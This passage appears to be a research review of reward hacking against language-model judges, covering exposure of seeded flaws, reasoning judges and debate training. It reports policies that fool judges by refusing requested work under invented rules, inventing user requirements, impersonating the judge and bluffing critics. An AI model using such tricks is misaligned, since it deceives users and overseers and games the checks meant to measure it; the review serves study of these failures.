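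A developer watching the training answers could easily have missed the failure, because the small policy's accuracy on them rose from 23% to 47% under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. But a policy samples its answers at random during training, while Wang's test used its most likely answer to each problem. The most likely answers hardly improved, and most of the rise in training accuracy came from the sampled answers becoming more like them.

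The wrong answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the policy's total of 31 instead of 41. Of 220 such answers, the first error was a wrong plan for the problem in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54. The errors resemble those in Zhou's self-judging experiments, where a neat layout hid faulty arithmetic.

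Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, did all the computation and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking every figure and number. Wang fixed the plan for each stage before its training runs, but added the skill-gap measure and the correlations afterwards. The original plan included the key comparison, but only as a description, not a formal test.

Other experiments also suggest that the judge matters more than the policy's size. Gao and colleagues found that a policy five times as large exploited the same reward model about equally. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Among the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that a reference panel of models rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training, for each of three policy sizes. A policy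 trained against a stronger judge was still improving when training ended, while one trained against GPT-4o-mini had peaked earlier.

These comparisons cover few policy sizes, though. Wang acknowledges that testing only two sizes cannot rule out a threshold above which more capable policies exploit a judge much more.

### Exposure

A judge may accept many kinds of bad answer, and AUC doesn't predict which kind a policy will learn to write. Lyu and colleagues argue that this depends on two rates. Training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They define a flaw's *exposure* as

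exposure = N × p × F,

where N is the number of answers in each training step (256 in their experiments), p is the share of the policy's answers that have the flaw, and F is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is the number of rewards the flaw can expect to earn per step at the start of training.

This study covers fourteen kinds of empty answer, which contain no real mathematics and were already known to fool some judges. Some consist of meaningless characters, some just assert that the answer is correct, and others are worded as instructions to the judge. Unlike Wang's judges, the judges in this study had the answer key, so they only had to compare the submitted answer with the correct one.

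The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced such answers by itself (19 in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues *seeded* the flaws. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty ones. They made three versions of the policy, and each flaw made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. Together, the flaws made up about a quarter of the examples.

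Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2.

Because a quarter is an unrealistically large share, they also ran six tests with two flaws that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one test, the policy made an unsupported claim of authority in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The exposure of this flaw was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewards per step. The other flaw was promising a proof without giving one. The judge accepted it 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4. Someone auditing only the judge would have rated the empty proof as the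 greater danger, but the policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60, within the predicted range of 44 to 153. In all six tests, exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first.

A likely explanation is that the policy starts exploiting a flaw only after that flaw has produced a few hundred rewards, so the flaw that produces them fastest takes over. In the main runs, flaws had produced between 234 and 804 rewards before the policy began to exploit them, and doubling a flaw's exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began.

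Gupta and Joshi describe a similar rule for the "python" experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The damage depended on how often the policy initially produced the trigger, multiplied by the extra reward the trigger earned. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little extra reward for the policy to exploit it.

Acceptance alone is still a useful warning. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, ranking flaws by acceptance put an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure's main advantage is in predicting which flaw the policy exploits first.

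It is less useful for predicting what happens later. In four of the six two-flaw tests, the policy first exploited the more common flaw, although the judge accepted the other one more often. In three of those four, it had switched to the other flaw by step 300. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so once most of the group uses one flaw, only a flaw that the judge accepts more often can do better. The policy's habits therefore help determine which flaw it exploits first, but with longer training, the flaws the judge accepts most often may matter more, provided the policy still produces them.

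Fixing one flaw at a time may not help much either. In four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one flaw. When they blocked the flaw with the highest acceptance rate, the policy exploited a different flaw, the same one it had exploited in the original run. When they blocked the flaw it had exploited first, it learned to exploit another only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

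### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained the policy either on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts, or on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones.

The judges accepted the flaws about equally often in both cases, but GRPO made each success worth more on hard problems. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, an accepted answer receives an adjusted score of

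√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems (q = 0.20) and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones (q = 0.64). The formula gives about 1.9 for the hard problems and 0.7 for the easy ones, so an accepted flaw had more than twice the effect on hard problems than it had on easy ones.

On easy problems, many flaws gave the policy no advantage over an honest attempt. Training would reinforce a flaw that the judge accepts half the time if the judge accepts only 20% of the policy's ordinary answers, but would discourage the same flaw if the judge accepts 64% of them. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

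On a fixed set of problems, fewer are hard for a stronger policy, and it earns more reward from honest attempts. It therefore has less reason to exploit its judge, the opposite of what the gap account predicts. That may be why Wang's larger policy took longer than the smaller one to fool the 3-billion Qwen judge. This protection would disappear if developers gave stronger policies harder problems.

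### Accurate judges with exploitable flaws

A judge can become more accurate and easier to exploit at the same time. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. A rule compared each answer with the answer key, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge reconsidered the answers that the rule rejected. One run used an ordinary reasoning model as the judge, and another used the same model after further training as a judge. That training raised the share of correct answers the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

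The policy exploited the trained judge after about 450 steps, mostly with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. It did not exploit the untrained judge. Both judges had less than a quarter of the policy's parameters, so being smaller than the policy can't explain why only one was exploited.

Huang and colleagues noticed that the untrained model also accepted many empty answers, and guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues offer a better explanation. They trained the same seeded policies against the more accurate judge and its base model. The more accurate judge accepted two of the seeded flaws on 63% and 61% of problems, and the base model on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the base model only in the one run where a flaw's exposure was high enough. That policy was much smaller than Huang's,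 so it probably succeeded by producing the flaw more often rather than by being more capable.

The usual measure of accuracy missed this weakness because it covered only ordinary right and wrong answers. Further training can improve a judge on those while making it worse on answers that contain nothing to check. In Wang's experiments, the policies learned to write ordinary-looking wrong answers, which is probably why AUC was a better predictor there. Because of Huang's findings, Wang applies that result only to judges without special training.

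Raychev and colleagues found a similar trade-off in creative writing. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its agreement with the gold standard from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge reached a much higher peak rating (803) but fell to 501 by the end, compared with 542 for the policy trained with the original judge.

Larger judges accepted fewer empty answers in Huang's tests, but specialized training could outweigh size. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of them on average, while a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12.0%. The mathematics model was presumably better at solving the problems, so matching a policy's mathematical ability would not be enough to make a judge robust.

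The most robust judge that Lyu and colleagues trained against had half a billion parameters, a third of the policy's size. It had been trained specifically to compare answers with a key, and no flaw fooled it on more than 0.4% of problems. Even a flaw that appeared in 4% of the policy's answers would earn about 0.04 rewards per step, or 12 over the whole run, far fewer than the 234 or more that preceded exploitation in other runs. This judge also gives its verdict immediately. Huang and colleagues suspect that this helps, because an empty answer can steer a judge that writes out its reasoning first. When they trained a policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge of the same kind, the judge's scores stayed close to those of their gold standard.

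A judge this small probably needs the key. Wang tried an ordinary model of the same size without the key, and its AUC was 0.581, too close to guessing to use in training.

Larger and newer judges did not always resist the flaws. A 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026 accepted one kind of empty answer on 85% of problems, but rarely accepted the other kinds. A newer 27-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems.

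The judge common to both studies is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Wang's experiments it was the hardest to fool, although it had no answer key. Lyu and colleagues gave it the key, yet it accepted one seeded flaw on 69% of problems and another on 86%, and the policy began exploiting it by step 40 in both two-flaw tests. Wang seeded no flaws, and the policies in those experiments never learned to write empty answers. The same judge can therefore resist one policy and be exploited by another of similar size, depending on what each policy already tends to write.

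## Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first, although reasoning usually makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning also protects a judge from exploitation on open-ended requests.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download, as their gold standard. It scored chatbot answers from 0 to 9, and they used its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score, a method called *distillation*. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching its score.

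Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies with GRPO: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and Qwen3 with 4 billion. As in Gao's experiments, the gold standard supplied the judges' training labels but never rewarded a policy directly. Policies had attacked the judge in preliminary trials, so Liu and colleagues marked where the answer began and ended in the scoring instructions, and instructed the judge to give a very low score to any answer crafted to win a high one.

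### Two very different results

The policies exploited every non-reasoning judge. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was at least 1.75 times the size of each policy, did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also penalized the Llama policy for moving away from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried stopped the exploitation.

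The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do much better. Their policies also earned nearly the maximum score from them, but this time the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, was less successful, though its policies peaked higher and then declined less than those of the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

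Based on these scores alone, a judge half the size of its policy seems able to resist exploitation if it reasons before scoring, but Liu and colleagues also read the answers.

### What the policies had learned

One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, citing supposed platform rules against it. It then added a fake end-of-answer marker, a comment praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly what the user had requested. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

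The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave a 9 to the answer that refused to write the essay. Its written reasoning treated the invented rule as real and concluded that refusing was correct and that the answer contained no adversarial content. It had carried out the check in its instructions but reached the wrong conclusion. The strategy still worked after Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules against this specific pattern and placing some of them in the system message, which the model is trained to prioritize over other text.

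OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to reason about safety policies before it answers, so a refusal that quotes a policy may resemble what it learned to treat as good behaviour. The smaller judges learned to imitate its reasoning and may have picked up the same weakness. That would explain how an 8-billion-parameter model could learn to fool a 120-billion-parameter one that had never given it a reward. These sizes exaggerate the difference in computation, though, because gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

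The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard is a widely used test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 92.4% and a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%. On hard prompts, such as software engineering and mathematics, the policy scored 39.1%, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reference model for those prompts was stronger, so this score is not directly comparable with the one for creative writing. The attack on KataGo had transferred far less well to other Go programs. However, the two Qwen policies scored much lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, so training with a reasoning judge doesn't always produce a strategy that works this widely.

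### Inventing the user's requirements

Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to compare two answers instead of scoring one. In policy training, each answer's reward was the share of other answers in its group that it beat. This took about six times as long as training with single scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size. As before, the gold standard's ratings showed that policies trained with the non-reasoning judge severely exploited it, while those trained with the reasoning judge appeared to succeed.

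The Llama policy trained against this reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. These scores are corrected for style, such as length and formatting. Without the correction, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the correction removed only a small part of its advantage.

In one example, a user asked for a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a short script and then restated the request with detailed formatting requirements that the user had never given. Its answer met these requirements. The reference model's answer did not, as that model was never given them. GPT-4.1 treated the requirements as the user's, marked the reference answer down for ignoring them, and gave the policy the strongest possible verdict. The policy's script would not have run, because it calls a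 screenshot function that its video library doesn't have.

For hard prompts like this one, Arena-Hard requires the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two. This resembles the commit-first rule that helped Zhou's judge on arithmetic. But GPT-4.1 could already see both answers, and it copied the policy's script as its own, including the faulty function and the invented headings. Its answer therefore provided no independent check on the policy's.

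### Agreement scores and training results

Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers. The table reports this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The last column describes how the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b changed during training.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Scores from gpt-oss-120b |
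|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Showed exploitation |
| 8 billion, reasoning at high effort | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning at medium effort | Same method, shorter reasoning | 86.0 | Higher than at low effort, lower than at high |
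| 8 billion, reasoning at low effort | Same method, very short reasoning | 79.9 | Showed exploitation |
| 8 billion, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Showed exploitation |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | Scores only | 87.8 | Showed exploitation |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | Scores, with rubrics | 89.7 | Showed exploitation |

The policies exploited the judge with the highest agreement. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising under one and showed exploitation under the other. Accuracy was also a poor guide to exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where predicting that policies would exploit the less accurate judges did worse than guessing (AUC 0.379).

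Distillation made the most striking difference. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone were no harder to exploit than judges that didn't reason. An ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned but had no training as a judge also did poorly. Its own scores for the policies rose quickly, while gpt-oss-120b's scores improved very little. Reasoning before the verdict was therefore not enough to raise gpt-oss-120b's scores substantially.

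For the rubric test, gpt-oss-120b wrote specific criteria for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used them during training and when scoring policies. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. They added only about two points to the trained judge's agreement, and policies still exploited the trained judge.

Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason at low, medium or high effort and trained a separate judge to imitate it at each level. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively, before their verdicts. Policies took longer to earn high scores from the medium-effort judge than from the low-effort one, and gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with the medium-effort judge higher. On average, it rated those trained with the high-effort judge higher still.

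Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to be effective. But many of the highest-scoring answers in these experiments were written to deceive. Distillation and longer reasoning may instead have made each judge fail more like gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, so that whatever fooled one also fooled the other. The ablations don't show whether the judges became better at recognizing good answers or just copied more of the gold standard's mistakes.

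### How a gold standard hides exploitation

Let J be the training judge's score for an answer, G the gold standard's score, and V the score that the answer deserves. The amount by which the judge overrates the answer is

J − V = (J − G) + (G − V).

An experiment that uses a model as its gold standard measures only J − G, on the assumption that G − V is small. For the refused essay, J and G were both close to 9, while a reader who wanted the essay would presumably put V close to 0. The experiment therefore measured almost no exploitation, although the judge had overrated the answer by nearly the whole scale. The more closely a judge reproduces the gold standard's mistakes, the smaller J − G is and the less exploitation the experiment can detect.

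A falling gold-standard score is therefore much better evidence than a rising one. The gold standard's errors can hide exploitation, but they are less likely to falsely suggest it while the judge's own score is near its maximum. The result for non-reasoning judges and the declines that Gao and colleagues measured are therefore well supported. The smallest reasoning judge also provides some evidence that reasoning helps, because gpt-oss-120b detected a decline in that judge's policies, and the decline was milder than without reasoning. The rising scores of the larger reasoning judges' policies need some other confirmation.

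An answer key, such as the one Wang used, avoids this problem on questions with definite answers, because no argument inside an answer can change the key. On open-ended requests, people can read a sample of the answers. Liu and colleagues found the strategy that way. They had not been able to see it from gpt-oss-120b's rising scores, and a second judge, GPT-4.1, had been just as easy to fool. Reading answers may not be enough when a policy's errors are subtle, but noticing the missing essay took no expert knowledge.

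Some of the slow early rise in the gold standard's scores may have reflected real improvement. Liu and colleagues did not have people compare policies from before and after the sudden improvement, so it isn't clear whether stopping at around 700 steps would have produced a better chatbot. Both fooled judges were released in 2025, and newer models might recognize the invented rules and requirements. But a policy trained against those models could learn a different strategy.

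### Later tests with reasoning judges

There seems to be no direct replication of the study. The closest later test is the work on short stories by Raychev and colleagues. Their reasoning judges were more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict, but policies trained against the reasoning judges were usually worse. Those policies also lost more of their peak rating by the end of training, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60.

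This agrees with one of the ablations, though it may look like the opposite of Liu's result. Raychev's reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning alone, as Liu's unsuccessful ones did. The gold standard gave only verdicts, so they had no reasoning to copy from it. Raychev and colleagues also tried distilling the reasoning of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model into a 4-billion-parameter judge, which raised its accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy far more, so they chose it for their policy experiments.

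Raychev and colleagues also raise a doubt about their own gold standard. On stories unlike its training data, a judge may revert to the preferences of the model it started from. Because the gold standard and the verdict-only judges gave verdicts in the same way, they may have reverted to similar preferences, which would explain part of the verdict-only judges' advantage. Raychev and colleagues suggest comparing the gold standard with the model it started from, on stories from early and late in policy training, but they have not done this.

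*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead used gpt-oss-120b as the judge that rewarded the policy, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference. At each check, all three rejected 15–21% of the criteria that gpt-oss-120b had newly credited in medicine and 19–28% of those in science. These shares did not grow during training, but they did for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge in the study.

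GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger judge, but both made the same three kinds of mistakes. In 36% of all the wrong credits, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

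So gpt-oss-120b withstood this training much better than Liu's results might suggest. A judge may be harder to manipulate when it checks an answer against a specific criterion than when it gives an overall score, since an invented rule doesn't supply the medical fact that a criterion requires. But the policies, training data and length of training also differed, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

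However, a reliable judge did not make these policies better overall. The three reference models preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to its starting point on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting point on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

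The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Language-model judges usually favour length, so that bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter answers here. The experiment would have recorded an improvement with the rubric and a decline without it. No person compared the two policies, but the reversal shows that a gold standard depends on the question the judge is asked as well as on the model used as the judge.

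The same study tested a measure that doesn't depend on another model's verdicts. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the measure correlated with the reference panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it stopped improving midway through training, while the judge's scores kept rising. But it measures only how well a policy has absorbed its rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

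Researchers can also avoid relying on a model as the truth by planting known flaws in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds chosen biases to a rubric judge and tracks how policies learn to exploit them. Because the researchers know in advance which behaviour counts as exploitation, they can also test automated methods for detecting it. A planted bias may be easier to recognize than one nobody has thought of, such as a tendency to overrate refusals that quote invented rules.

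Liu and colleagues recommend strengthening judges during development by training them on adversarial answers, updating their prompts and rubrics, and combining several of them. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) comes close to the first recommendation. It trains a judge alongside the policy to estimate how likely an answer is to come from a set of reference answers, and that estimate is the policy's only reward. On arithmetic, coding and chemistry tasks, this method matched or exceeded training with checkable rewards. Both the judge's capacity and its continued training were important to the result.

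A judge of this kind could probably learn to reject Liu's refusals once they became common, because good reference answers would contain nothing like them. But the method needs good reference answers, and it rewards the policy for resembling them. When the policy wrote abstracts for grants from the US National Institutes of Health, it was better at fooling language-model judges and human experts than leading commercial models were. This is evidence that its abstracts looked genuine, but it doesn't show whether the research they described was worth funding.

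## A weak judge helped by a critic as strong as the policy

Most of the judges in these experiments had to find an answer's flaws by themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system, as capable as the first, point them out. The two systems argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward only by winning, so each gains by exposing the other's false claims. The judge has to follow the argument, which may take much less skill than checking the answer alone.

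### How a weak judge could settle hard questions

Suppose a judge has to decide how many primes there are below one million. The true count is 78,498. One debater, Alice, claims 78,499. The judge can't count them all, so it asks Alice how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of Alice's must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They then divide that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Bob needs more skill than the judge because he has to know which half contains the error at every step.

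Irving and colleagues show that the same approach works for problems far beyond NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof doesn't limit the debaters' computation, and the honest debater may need an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

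These proofs assume that the judge never makes a mistake on the last, simple step. For a learned judge, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They tested it on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Both could consult the judge while planning. On 88.9% of the images, the player arguing for the right digit won whichever wrong digit the other player argued for.

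The players in this game could not lie about a pixel, whereas a language model can misquote or invent evidence. Even so, the lies that worked followed a pattern. For example, a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues also expected debate to need a judge above some threshold of ability, but did not know whether people were above it.

Early tests of debate with language models gave mixed results, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit in Khan's study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

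Those two studies did not train the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did, using self-play, and judges became more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). But they assigned each debater a side, which was wrong half the time, so the result does not show whether training improves the policy's own answers. That is the most important question when a judge supplies the reward for training.

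### Training one model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

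The policy played two roles, with a different prompt for each. As the solver, it wrote a solution. As the critic, it read the solution and argued against it. The judge then decided whether the solver's final answer was right. In both roles, the policy could reason before responding, but the judge didn't see that reasoning. About half of each training batch trained the solver, and the rest trained the critic. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer from each debate.

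The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither reward depended on the answer key.

A critic helps if its objections lower the scores of wrong solutions more than those of right ones. Suppose the judge alone gives a right solution 0.8 and a wrong one 0.9. If the critic's best objection brings the wrong one down to 0.3 and the right one only to 0.6, training favours the right solution. But if a false objection can bring the right one down to 0.2, training favours the wrong solution again.

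To track exploitation, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. In the worked example near the start, the judge accepts 190 of 200 right answers and 80 of 800 wrong ones, so its MCC is 0.77. Midway through that training, it accepts 95 of 100 right answers and 600 of 900 wrong ones, so its MCC is 0.18. MCC also falls when a judge rejects too many right answers, which is the mistake a critic has an incentive to cause.

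### A slightly higher peak that lasts

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the MCC held steady for much longer. A solver trained with the answer key reached 77.3%.

Training with the answer key therefore gave a score 4.67 percentage points higher than training with the judge alone (77.30 − 72.63). Adding the critic raised the score by 2.11 points (74.74 − 72.63), which is 45% of that gap, as Kenton and colleagues report. The percentage is less certain than it looks, because they trained with the answer key only once. They estimate a 99.9% chance that the peak with a critic is higher than the peak without one, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem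 as independent.

Kenton and colleagues care more about the lasting accuracy than about the two extra points. The 72.6% was the peak of a run whose accuracy then fell, and a developer without an answer key couldn't have known to stop training there.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two players balanced, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and the solver got only half of each batch, so the same number of steps probably changed it less. But slower training doesn't explain everything. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through, and when they matched solvers and critics from nearby stages of training, neither side was clearly still improving after that point. A solver moving more slowly toward the same collapse would probably have kept changing.

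### What the solver and critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to write in the voice of the judge or of an opponent who approved of its work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this, and by 60%, nearly all did. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

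In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, at various times of day. The secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch, so it counted only the ways to choose which earlier letters remained and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. For each set of k letters left from the first seven, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives a total of 704.

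The solver then predicted how others would receive its answer, writing "Bob can't find flaws", although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

When training included a critic, the solver stopped impersonating anyone, though it still took shortcuts. In a later example, its answer depended on three positive numbers having a certain sum. The critic objected in under 100 words that no such numbers existed, and the judge worked through the equation and agreed. On another problem, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

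The rewards shaped the behavior of both the critic and the solver more than their instructions did. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did by the end, because confirming them earned no reward. In another experiment, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, once writing that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer", but later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally.

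Kenton and colleagues also tried helping the judge without a critic. Showing it two solutions and asking which was better led to faster exploitation. Making the solver set out its work in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to worse exploitation. Training on a fifth of the problems sped up exploitation. Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did. A likely reason is that a trick that fools the judge can work on any problem, while a mathematical method works on only some.

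### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The solver exploited this judge much faster without a critic. A critic helped, but the judge's MCC was still much less stable than the normal judge's with a critic.

Adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, recovered much of the performance lost by weakening the judge. The solver's accuracy came close to the level it reached with the normal judge and a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference, probably because that judge was already doing well without it.

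The arguments themselves did not get better. In the two-turn debates with the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. Using bold type and capitals, it invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver was given a third turn, it responded with capitals and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had in the two-turn debates. A debate can still help a judge when both sides bluff, if each side exposes some of the other's bluffs.

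### When the critic exploits the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The judge's bias toward length, common among language-model judges, now helped the critic. The solver's accuracy collapsed, according to a post by the same team, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. They think exploitation of the judge is the default result of debate training, at least with current models, unless designers restrict the players.

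The 150-word limit is too short to explain some subtle errors. The critic also has an advantage over the solver because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to anticipate every possible attack.

The post compares the ideal critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, even a lying critic is doing its job, because only the solver's first answer is kept after training. The critic's lies can improve that answer by forcing the solver to make its reasoning harder to attack, but they do harm when they work about as well against right solutions as against wrong ones.

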